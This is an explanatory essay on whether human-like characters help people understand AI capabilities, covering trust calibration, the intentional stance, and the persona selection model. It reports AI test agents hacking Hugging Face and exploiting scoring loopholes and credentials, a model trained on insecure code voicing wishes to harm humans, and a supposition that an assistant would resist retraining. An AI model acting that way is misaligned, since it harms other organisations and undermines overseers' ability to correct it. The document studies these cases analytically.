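# Do human-like characters help or hinder people's understanding of what AI systems can do?

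## Personification, capability and calibrated trust

Personification of artificial intelligence (AI) means presenting an AI system as a person or character, either through its design or through what people say about it. Companies give their assistants names, voices and personalities. Journalists and novelists tell stories in which the systems are characters, and many users talk to the software much as they would to a colleague. Defenders argue that a character makes a very capable machine understandable, because people have a lifetime of experience predicting other people. Critics argue that the character leads people to trust the machine where they should not.

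Much of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. A person can like an assistant without knowing which tasks it will fail at, or know its weak points and still accept its answers because they don't have time to check them. People need to understand what the system can do on a given kind of task, and how reliably. AI systems tend to have uneven ability, doing well on some tasks people find hard and failing on others people find easy. An overall impression of such a system may therefore be accurate on average but still be a poor guide to any single question.

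### Where the human likeness comes from

An AI system's human likeness can come from its developer, an outside storyteller or the user, and evidence about one source may not apply to the others.

Developers invite people to see a system as a person by giving it human-like cues, such as a name, a voice, the word "I" or small talk. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses the term anthropomimesis for human-like qualities that designers build in. It reserves anthropomorphism for the human traits, such as feelings or intentions, that users attribute to a machine, whether or not its design includes them. The distinction is less clear for software that produces language. Until recently only people used language, as *AI Automatons* (2025) points out, so a system that has learned from human writing readily seems human even when nobody meant it to.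 *Humanizing Machines* (2025) describes a two-way process in which designers embed cues and users, in turn, project agency and mental states onto the system.

Writers can personify an AI system without changing the system itself. In Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), for instance, the chatbot Claude appears as an overly thoughtful colleague who spends too much time in the library. This description can shape what readers who have never used Claude expect of it, and Anthropic, Claude's developer, cannot undo that by redesigning the product. Broader stories about AI can also shape the expectations of people who have never used a particular system. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) finds grand narratives of an imminent revolution of thinking machines throughout the field's 70-year history.

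Users also attribute human traits to programs with very little encouragement. A classic example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, and it came to be seen as "the first chatbot" only after it became famous. In its best-known version, ELIZA played a psychotherapist. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes how simple rules picked out keywords in what the user typed and produced plausible follow-up questions from fixed scripts. If a user mentioned their mother, for example, ELIZA might ask to hear more about their family. Weizenbaum was astonished that people, including professionals, credited the program with empathy and personality. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect, a name that *Chatbots Output Meaningful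 (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes from a 1995 work by Douglas Hofstadter. Weizenbaum was reporting what he saw rather than running an experiment, and the therapist role itself somewhat encouraged users to see these traits.

From the 1990s on, Clifford Nass and colleagues found in experiments that people apply social rules and expectations to computers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, summarises one of the results. Computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while a more tentative "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones, though either phrase can accompany good or bad advice.

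The tendency seems to persist even when people know that the author is a machine. Nautilus reports an experiment by Sophie Körner and colleagues in Mainz, who had 70 people and seven chatbots write short descriptions of themselves. Ten human judges then rated each author's personality and guessed whether the author was human. They guessed correctly about 83 percent of the time, and they could still identify traits such as openness and conscientiousness from a few paragraphs of a chatbot's text. Because the researchers asked for the ratings, the experiment does not show how often people read a personality into such text without being asked.

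### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is first trained to predict text. It receives passages of human writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After a great many repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including the speech of all sorts of people. It has no settled role at this stage. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since both occur in human writing.

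Developers turn this predictor into an assistant in a second stage, post-training. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, an explanation for general readers, the user's request fills one turn of a written dialogue, and the model completes the next turn, which belongs to a character named "Assistant". Post-training promotes replies in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful, and suppresses replies in which it is ineffective or harmful. The result is a persona, a character with fairly stable traits, distinct from the model that produces it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes users as interacting with this character. The persona may keep much the same manner from one task to the next, but post-training does not guarantee that its answers are equally consistent in accuracy.

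A user can predict how a human-like character will behave by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program does this when she assumes that it wants to protect its queen. She does not need to decide whether the program really wants anything, because the stance is useful as long as the predictions are right.

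### Calibrated and warranted trust

Research on trust in machines is older than chatbots, and much of its vocabulary comes from the study of autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as accepting, checking or rejecting the system's output. Their review opens with cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered. Researchers now use "over-reliance" for accepting a system's output when it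 is wrong and "under-reliance" for rejecting it when it is right.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its state at a particular moment, rather than to the system as a whole. Specificity to the function matters most for a user of an assistant with uneven ability, because calibrated trust has to rise and fall with the assistant's reliability on each task.

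A user's trust can still match a system's capability by luck. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore look at what causes the trust. They call a system trustworthy if it can keep to a stated "contract", such as making correct predictions, and they call trust warranted if that trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a user trusts a program because its interface is polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so this user will often be right. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change. Some trust can therefore be appropriate without being warranted, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows.

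Jacovi and colleagues derive a test from this. Researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Researchers could use the same test for a name or a warm voice as for the polished screen.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates performance trust, which concerns a system's reliability and ability, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. Many questionnaires mix the two. One widely used scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". A friendly persona could raise a score on such a scale by making the system seem sincere, without changing people's beliefs about its accuracy.

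People's stated attitudes to AI also differ from their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study, still a preprint, in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. Some philosophers argue that people merely rely on AI, because genuine trust requires the trusted party to have good will or a sense of obligation, and software has neither. Everett and colleagues reply that whether people treat AI systems as things to be trusted is a separate question, and the evidence suggests that they do.

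### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions of type A and 100 of type B, and gets 90 of the type A questions and 40 of the type B questions right. One user does not know that its accuracy differs between the types and accepts half of the answers to each at random. On average, this user accepts 35 wrong answers (5 of type A and 30 of type B) and rejects 65 right ones (45 of type A and 20 of type B), for a total of 100 errors.

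A better-informed user also accepts 100 answers, but chooses every answer of type A and none of type B. This user makes 50 errors, accepting 10 wrong answers and rejecting 40 right ones.

| Rule the user follows | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each type, at random | 100 | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| All of type A, none of type B | 100 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
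| Every answer | 200 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A change in average trust therefore does not show whether understanding improved. The last row shows what would happen if a charming persona persuaded the first user to accept everything. Errors would fall from 100 to 70, even though the user had learned nothing about the difference between A and B. Wrong answers accepted would double, from 35 to 70, and in medicine or law those errors may do the most harm. Sorting the questions by type reduces both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, so it helps however one weighs them.

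Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this distinction a formal basis. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. They then compare three expected payoffs:

- *R*, the best payoff open to an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two recommendations
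- *R*ᵐ, the best payoff open to an ideal decision-maker who must keep to the actual person's reliance level
- *B*, the payoff the person actually gets

The gap *R* − *R*ᵐ is the loss from relying too much or too little overall. The gap *R*ᵐ − *B* is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, which they call discrimination loss. (They also divide both gaps by the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from having the two recommendations together, so that studies become comparable.)

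The example can be scored by treating the questions as yes-or-no, taking rejection to mean giving the opposite answer, and awarding a point for each correct final answer. An ideal decision-maker who can see only a question's type accepts answers to type A questions and rejects answers to type B questions. This earns 150 points at a reliance level of one half, so *R* and *R*ᵐ are both 150. The random user has the same reliance level but earns 100, and the shortfall of 50 is all discrimination loss. The user who accepts everything earns 130, and the shortfall of 20 is all over-reliance, because this user never chooses which answers to accept.

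### Three ways to measure the effect of a character

The simplest measure is reported trust. Researchers use questionnaires to record whether people like a system and feel willing to depend on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, cites recent evidence that these scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A study that finds only higher reported trust in a named or talkative assistant does not show whether people understood the assistant better.

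Comparing reliance with accuracy is more informative, because it shows which answers people accept and whether those answers are right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which participants give their own answer, see the AI's advice, and then make a final decision. Researchers can then calculate how often people who began with a wrong answer switched to correct advice, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it despite incorrect advice. Someone who accepts all advice gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether people accepted the right advice, and Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, warns against inferring calibration from them. He adds that some people refuse advice on principle, for example out of concern for dignity, so rejecting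 a right answer is not always a failure of understanding.

The remaining measure is correct prediction of what the system can do. Researchers ask people to predict which tasks the system will get right, or what output it will give, and check their forecasts against the results. Jacovi and colleagues call the forecasting of outputs simulatability, and regard it as one indirect sign that trust has served its purpose. In the worked example, a user who forecast success on every A question and failure on every B question would be right 150 times out of 200, compared with 130 for one who forecast success throughout and about 100 for one who guessed. This measure most closely matches the claim that characters make machines understandable. It does not show what people will do with that understanding. Lee and See note that operators may trust an automatic system, intend to use it, and still leave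 it off because they have no time to engage it.

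## The arguments for and against treating AI as a character

People who defend describing AI in human terms mostly give practical reasons. Critics object that these terms lead people to false assumptions about what a system can do and who is responsible for it. Experiments could test most of these claims, but both sides often argue from single examples.

### Predicting what a system will do

The practical case for treating AI as a character goes back to *Intentional Systems*, in which Dennett (1971) distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, a person works out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the person follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine carries them out without breaking down. Dennett thought the best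 chess programs were already too complex in 1971 for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player assumes that the program is well designed for winning, works out the most rational move given the program's goals and its information about the board, and expects that move.

Dennett regarded the choice of stance as pragmatic, so the same person could treat the chess computer as a rational opponent during a game and as a set of circuits when repairing it. He added that anyone could refuse on principle to take the intentional stance, but would then lose to the computer.

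Ethan Mollick (2024), who teaches at the Wharton School, applies similar reasoning to chatbots in *On the necessity of a sin*. He advises people to treat chatbots as a kind of "alien person", although he does not think they have feelings or a sense of self. He argues that people who expect ordinary software will misjudge them. Ordinary software repeats a process consistently and calculates well, whereas the language models of early 2024 were poor at both but good at writing and coming up with ideas. Their typical faults, such as invented facts and occasional laziness, also seemed more like a person's than a program's.

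Mollick describes asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for an animation that zooms into a picture of a dog. The model first replied that this was impossible. After some encouragement it produced a link to a file that did not exist, and after a sterner message it produced a working animation. He concludes that managers and teachers are often the best users, since they are practised at spotting and correcting other people's mistakes. However, the encouragement may not have made the difference. As Mollick points out, a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so simply asking again might have worked.

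In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs* (2025), the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that the analogy with people should hold because post-training gives an assistant a single personality, much as the persona selection model describes. Users can hold hundreds of conversations with an assistant and get the same kinds of answers. He also argues on moral grounds that it is safer to be generous, because people have often denied inner lives to animals and to other humans, and have usually been wrong. That may be a good reason to be polite to a chatbot, but it has no bearing on whether human terms help anyone judge its answers.

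His follow-up essay, *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026), makes a stronger claim about prediction. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Goedecke wrote the essay during the dispute over Dwarkesh Patel's description of these agents as a "civilization", which Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) also discusses. He reports that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group after others persuaded them to, and that some worked on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit. Planners directed executors, and a few agents argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke argues that expecting roughly human behaviour explains all of this with one assumption, while treating the agents as ordinary programs requires a new theory for each item. He compares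 this with saying that Amazon "wants" something, or that the chess engine Stockfish is trying to protect its king, which explains a move better than saying that it is multiplying numbers.

These examples don't all support the same conclusion. Stockfish is nothing like a person, but the remark about its king works because the engine is so good at chess that we can usually assume its moves serve a sensible purpose. Dennett said explicitly that his stance borrows only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and leaves out peculiarly human inclinations and foibles, which is why he called it "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing." Mollick and Goedecke include the foibles too. A prediction that a model will be lazy, or will sacrifice itself for the group, depends on how closely the model resembles people, not just on how rational it is. Their claim is therefore stronger than Dennett's,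 and it could be false even of a system to which his stance applies.

*Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* (2026) gives a more direct explanation of what the agents did, which is that developers had been working on exactly these abilities, including the coordination of several agents on parallel parts of a task. On this view, it was surprising that the agents found a channel for passing messages, but not that they then divided the work and followed one another's instructions. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) compares the agents with a virus. An infection also involves complex interactions and coordination, and a scientist could describe it in equally dramatic terms, but the virus needs no loyalty or fear of death.

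Goedecke could accept both points, since he makes no claim about what the agents felt. The bigger problem is that he explained their behaviour after seeing it. Human groups also panic, cheat and inform on one another, so the analogy with people would have fitted many other outcomes about as well. He does say that people who thought in human terms arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009. But a successful prediction picked out afterwards is weak evidence unless someone also counts the failed ones. In a fairer test, people would write down their forecasts before seeing what the system does.

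### Why intentions do not reveal ability

Even someone who could predict perfectly what a system will attempt might not know whether it will succeed. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), explains that Dennett's approach, the intentional stance, applies to any object whose behaviour people can usefully predict by assuming that it will behave rationally. People who use it therefore assume that the system is fairly competent. A chess player who expects a program to make the best move will be wrong wherever the program has a weakness, and Dennett accepted that some of these lapses are unpredictable in principle from the intentional stance. He expected people to start with a high opinion of a system and lower it as they discovered flaws.

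This works fairly well for a chess program, which does only one thing, but an assistant with uneven ability is harder to judge. In the earlier worked example, a user who thinks the assistant is trying to help will assume that it tries equally hard on type A and type B questions. That may describe the assistant's manner well, but the user can't learn from it that accuracy differs by 50 points between the two types.

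Goedecke concedes in a footnote that capabilities are plausibly independent of how human-like a system is. Mollick and his co-authors call AI's uneven ability the "jagged frontier", and in an interview with Sana Labs he says that it changes over time. His interviewer remarks that models were good enough to win gold in mathematical olympiads when ChatGPT had only just become able to count the letter r in "strawberry". Almost any person who can win an olympiad medal can count the letters in a word, so anyone judging the models by analogy with people would be wrong here. Memorising the exceptions helps only for a while, because developers keep fixing them. Mollick has told Knowledge at Wharton that treating AI like a person is the best way to work with it, and that this leaves the user in an "interesting trap".

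A character can convey that a system is unreliable, and Mollick thinks more obviously fake personalities might lower some of the risks. He writes that people are not used to computers making errors, but they know not to completely trust "Sydney", a slightly over-the-top and stressed-out intern, however useful she is.

Sydney might well make people more careful, but about right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose that after meeting Sydney, the random user in the worked example accepted a quarter of both the right and the wrong answers instead of half. The user would accept about 18 wrong answers instead of 35, but would also reject about 98 right ones instead of 65, so total errors would rise from 100 to 115. This could still be worthwhile where wrong answers are dangerous. To learn which answers to check, though, the user would need a character with the same strengths and weaknesses as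 the system, and would have to know what those strengths and weaknesses were.

### A familiar word in place of an explanation

Describing AI in human terms also takes fewer words. Goedecke gives the example "4o is more obsequious", which compares two OpenAI models, 4o and o3. The mechanical version would be that 4o more often produces language sequences that a human would read as obsequious. He compares insisting on this version to refusing to call a television drama character unpleasant on the grounds that the writers only wrote lines that viewers would find unpleasant in a real person. Mollick adds that many people avoid AI because they "don't know computer stuff", which he thinks makes about as much sense as letting only chemists paint because only they understand the pigments. Even experts could not give users a complete explanation, since computer scientists do not really know why language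 models can do all the things they do.

The main objection dates from Drew McDermott's 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". McDermott, a computer scientist, criticised the names that AI researchers gave to parts of their programs, which he called "wishful mnemonics". According to a column in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove, and he may mislead himself more than anyone else. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that it implements some part of understanding.

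Yudkowsky repeats another of McDermott's examples in *Truly Part of You*. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer changes the second label to G1073, the program works as before, but "happiness is a G1073" looks much less impressive. All the apparent knowledge of psychology came from the English words, which only the human reader understood.

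In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie (2026) extend the criticism to today's public vocabulary. They accept that metaphors are helpful shortcuts and that technical descriptions mean little to the average user, but they argue that a familiar word creates "an impression of understanding". They object to verbs of thought, such as "recognize", and to verbs of communication, such as "told" or "lied". Even the term "artificial intelligence" may mislead, because in some research people associated it with greater competence than terms such as "decision support systems". Bender (2026) explains that the label covers separate, purpose-built systems that predict how proteins fold, play chess or translate, so a reader who imagines one thing doing all of these tasks will credit it with a flexible, general ability.

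The word "hallucination" implies a false explanation of chatbot errors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several objections to it. In ordinary use, the word describes someone who normally perceives the world correctly but has temporarily stopped. Applied to a chatbot, it can lead people to believe that the system knows the truth and is only momentarily erratic. But a language model produces false statements the same way it produces true ones, by continuing text, so users who wait for signs of a lapse are looking for the wrong thing. Some critics prefer "confabulation", and others "mirage", which places the illusion in the user instead of the machine.

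McDermott's test counts less against words for a system's manner, which can summarise behaviour that people have observed, than against words for mental abilities, which often stand in for tests that nobody has described. If G1073 replaces "obsequious" in Goedecke's sentence, a reader who asks what G1073 means can be told that 4o flatters its users and agrees with them more often than o3 does, which researchers can count. If a company advertises an assistant that "understands contracts", replacing "understands" in the same way leaves the customer with no information about which clauses the assistant reads correctly, or how often.

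This objection is weaker against characters than against terms like "reasoning", because a character mostly describes manner. The risk is that people infer ability from manner. A reader who hears that Claude is like an overly thoughtful colleague may conclude that its answers are well checked.

Bender and Inie recommend saying what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", to shift attention from the machine's supposed skills to people's purposes. This removes the suggestion of a mind, but users can't learn from either phrase what mistakes the system makes. An assistant could be good for drafting letters and still get many of the dates wrong, which a user needs to know.

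### Assumptions about people and about machines

Without the character, users would still have preconceptions about machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, reject assumptions about AI based on either humans or machines. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use "mechanomorphism" for thinking about AI as if it were a "mere machine", and so expecting it to be rigid, cold or unimaginative. They regard this and anthropomorphism as versions of one mistake, the belief that a mind must work like a human mind to work at all.

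Yudkowsky and Soares criticise arguments that treat AI as a person or a simple machine, even when those arguments favour their own conclusion. One such argument is that AIs will take revenge on humanity for making them work without pay, which assumes human emotions without giving any reason to expect them. Another is that an AI will blindly pursue its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people wanted something else, which treats it like a runaway lawnmower. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what people wanted, but they worry that it would not care.

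Their main example of mechanomorphism is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In 1989 he called the idea of losing to a computer ridiculous, because a machine would always remain a tool. In 1996 he played an early version of IBM's Deep Blue and was stunned when it sacrificed a pawn for a long-term advantage, a move he had thought no computer would make. Deep Blue found the advantage by searching through an enormous number of possible continuations, without any intuition for such positions. Kasparov still won the match. He wrote afterwards that he could figure out the computer's priorities and adjust his play, and that he thought he had a few years left, but he lost to Deep Blue the following year.

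The story, usually told as a lesson about underestimating machines, also bears on the argument about prediction. Kasparov had understood his opponent's goals well enough to beat it, but that understanding gave him a poor idea of how strong the next version would be.

The stereotype of a machine can also lead people to overestimate what AI can do. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of calculator may trust its figures because calculators don't invent answers. Mollick made this point when he wrote that people are not used to computers making errors. An experiment that compares a plain, impersonal interface with a friendly character therefore has no neutral baseline. It compares two sets of expectations, either of which may be wrong.

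Researchers have such expectations too. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) measured how often scientific abstracts describe AI systems in human terms. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in each sentence that mentions a system, and counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if a human pronoun fitted better at least once. In a large archive of papers on language technology, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022, and in a separate collection of computer science papers it kept rising through 2023 and 2024. This measures only wording, since a researcher can write that a model "struggles" without believing it feels strain.

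Ibrahim and Cheng are more interested in the assumptions behind the wording, and they examine five:

- Human-like methods are the best way to train models.
- Models need to reason about human values in order to be safe and helpful.
- Researchers should measure a model's capabilities in the ways they measure a person's.
- Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgements about intention.
- Using a model is like talking to another person.

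The assumption about measurement matters most for judging capability. Developers often report how well their models do on tests designed for people. Such a test can be short because a person who solves the sampled problems can usually solve others like them, but this may not be true of a model. Ibrahim and Cheng cite McCoy and colleagues, who reason that because models are trained to predict the next word, their performance should depend on how common a task is in the training data and how probable the particular words are, even when these don't make the task harder or easier for a person. McCoy and colleagues found failures of this kind in leading models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

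More recent models may no longer fail in those ways, but testers can still use the method to decide where to look for failures. It applies Dennett's design stance, predicting what a system can do from how it came to be. Treating the model as a person would not have led testers to expect that a task's rarity mattered more than its difficulty.

The other case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to "think step by step" and the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This improves results on many complex problems. Mollick presents it as a technique that fits treating AI like a person, and says that it helps users see where the AI's thinking went wrong. Ibrahim and Cheng instead explain the improvement by saying that the instruction steers the model towards the parts of its training data in which people explained their solutions. They cite one study in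 which demonstrations made of random tokens (the words and word fragments a model works with) improved performance as much as chain-of-thought did. In another, Hao and colleagues let a model work through the intermediate steps without words. Their method feeds the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, straight back into the model as the next input, instead of turning it into a word at each step.

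If Ibrahim and Cheng are right, users should be careful with the steps a model writes out. Freire and colleagues likewise warn that these steps may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer. A teacher can often tell from a pupil's working whether the pupil has understood the method, but a model's working may look sound even when the model reached the answer in some other way.

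Ibrahim and Cheng accept comparisons with people, which led researchers to chain-of-thought prompting, but want the field to pursue other approaches as well. They are particularly concerned about circular tests, in which developers train a model to write with human-like traits and evaluators then look for expressions of discomfort or hesitation as signs of what is going on inside it. Those expressions may only be a style that the model learned in post-training. In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, Costa (2026) makes a similar criticism of safety research, including Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment". Costa argues that human categories such as "intention" affect how researchers construct the tests as well as how they interpret the results.

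### Who gets the blame

Some critics worry more about responsibility than ability. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complains that models are now said to "go rogue" and "escape" like prisoners, and to "hallucinate" where other products would malfunction. This language is convenient for the companies, because people who believe the agents acted autonomously will pay less attention to human responsibility. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, writing in the Los Angeles Times (2026), accuses companies of acting as if their AI were a curious child that had "learned" something unexpected. Bender and Inie see the same problem in everyday sentences such as "ChatGPT helps the students", which put the system in the place of the people who built it or use it.

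Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that anthropomorphism shields the technical blunders behind the Hugging Face attack from scrutiny and even earns OpenAI admiration. In comments published by the university, she describes agents that could improve their score through undesirable actions without anyone noticing, vulnerabilities in the isolated test environment, and publicly exposed credentials that gave access to servers.

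Goedecke, responding to *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026), thinks this whole line of criticism is confused. By his account, the essay ends by blaming OpenAI for not building in enough safeguards. He agrees that OpenAI is to blame, but denies that this has anything to do with whether the agents are human-like. He argues that if overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without proving that the interns were mere statistical processes.

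Logically, he is right. But the critics also claim that readers blame a company less when the AI is the subject of the sentence, and that may be true. Freire and colleagues cite work by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing AI as an agent or as an instrument influenced how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators. The example of the interns also partly supports the critics. Interns are people, and most observers would blame them as well as their employer. Nobody can sue software or dismiss it for misconduct, so if readers assign it part of the blame, no one is held responsible for that part.

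Dooms's list also helps readers understand what the agents could do. Readers who know about the scoring system and the exposed credentials can see which conditions made the attack possible and ask whether another test has the same faults, whereas those who read only that the agents went rogue learn about a supposed motive.

### From a friendly voice to overestimated ability

Freire and colleagues collect 21 concerns about human-like AI and sort them into five groups. Epistemic risks concern belief and trust. Affective risks concern attachment and misplaced empathy. Risks to human agency include loss of skills and autonomy. Normative risks include misplaced blame and moral status. Societal and institutional risks range from commercial manipulation to weak oversight. The groups overlap, and the classification does not rank the concerns by how common or severe they are.

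One epistemic argument against treating AI as a character is that it can lead users to overestimate the system's ability. A human name, a conversational style or a friendly voice encourages users to respond to the system as if it were a person. Fluent, confident speech often suggests that a person knows the subject, so users trust the system's statements more than its accuracy justifies and check fewer of them.

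Shaw and Nave call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Freire and colleagues describe Shaw and Nave's three experiments, in which 1,372 people took a reasoning test and could consult an AI assistant whose advice was sometimes accurate and sometimes faulty. People did better with accurate advice, but with faulty advice they did worse than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. The experiments show that uncritical acceptance can do harm, but they do not show that a name or a voice causes it, because Shaw and Nave did not test human-like cues.

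Freire and colleagues themselves write that the relationship between anthropomorphism and trust is "not straightforward". They cite a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. People who credited it with more emotions and feelings were slightly less likely to take its advice, and those who believed it was conscious were no more likely to. The study doesn't establish that any of these beliefs caused the behaviour, but its results fit poorly with the simple version of the argument, that anything that makes a system seem more human also makes people trust its answers. A character that seems warm may affect trust differently from one that seems clever.

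### What each argument predicts

Several of these arguments could be right at once. For example, a character might help people predict an assistant's tone but mislead them about its accuracy, so an experiment on one cannot settle the other. For each claim, the table gives a result we would expect if it were true and a result that would count against it.

| Claim | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
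|---|---|---|
| Human terms predict behaviour | People who think of a system as a character forecast what it will attempt or refuse better than people with a mechanical description | Their advance forecasts are no better, even if their explanations afterwards sound convincing |
| Predicting intentions does not predict ability | The same people are no better at forecasting which tasks the system will get right | Their forecasts of success improve task by task |
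| A character makes a complex system comprehensible | People who learn about the character can answer new questions about the system correctly | They feel better informed but do no better on new questions |
| Human and mechanical pictures both carry false assumptions | People who see a system do something hard wrongly expect it to manage easier tasks, while those who think of a machine wrongly expect exactness or rigidity | Both groups make the same mistakes |
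| Agent language excuses the makers | Readers blame the company less when the same facts appear with the AI as the subject | The wording makes no difference to the blame |
| Human-like cues lead to overestimated ability | Adding a name or voice, with accuracy unchanged, makes people expect more correct answers and accept more wrong ones | Expectations and acceptance of wrong answers stay the same |

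## Tests on models: what an assistant's character predicts

A description of an assistant's character can help people predict its behaviour only if the assistant has fairly stable traits that affect what it does. Researchers can test this on models without involving users. For example, they can train a model on one narrow habit and see whether its other behaviour changes as a person's would. Most of this work concerns what models are inclined to do. Fewer experiments connect character with accuracy, which matters more to someone deciding whether to accept an answer.

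### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, starts from what a model must learn during pre-training, when it is trained to predict text. One example is an unfinished story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job and doesn't know that he is seeking it himself. To continue the story convincingly, a model has to represent what Linda believes and what David wants. Predicting speeches and arguments on web forums requires similar abilities. By the end of pre-training, the model can therefore simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots.

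Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this theory, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Training a model to give a certain reply to a certain request shifts it towards the sort of character who would reply that way, and it picks up that character's other traits. In the strictest version, the model starts with many hypotheses about the character, and each example gives more weight to those that predicted the reply and less to the rest.

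To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model starts with a 98 percent probability that the Assistant is a competent helper and a 2 percent probability that it is a saboteur. When asked for ordinary code, the helper would leave a security hole 1 percent of the time and the saboteur 80 percent of the time. After one training example with a security hole, the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur rises to (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01), or about 62 percent. Real training moves a model in much smaller steps, but thousands of examples can push it in the same direction. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this account goes somewhat too far, partly because post-training also creates a few new internal features.

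The theory separates the character from the model that plays it. People can discuss what Hamlet wants without a theory of Shakespeare's brain. Similarly, Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to discuss the Assistant's goals and beliefs, whether or not the underlying system is human-like. They apply the intentional stance to the character, which lets them predict its behavior. For instance, if Claude's character prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will probably also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

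### Narrow training with broad effects

Some of the evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which narrow training had unexpectedly broad effects. In one experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although the training had no apparent connection with either. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It makes sense if the model is understood in human terms, because someone who slips security holes into other people's software is probably malicious in other ways. It would be surprising if the model had learned only a coding habit. In a more harmless case, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth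 century.

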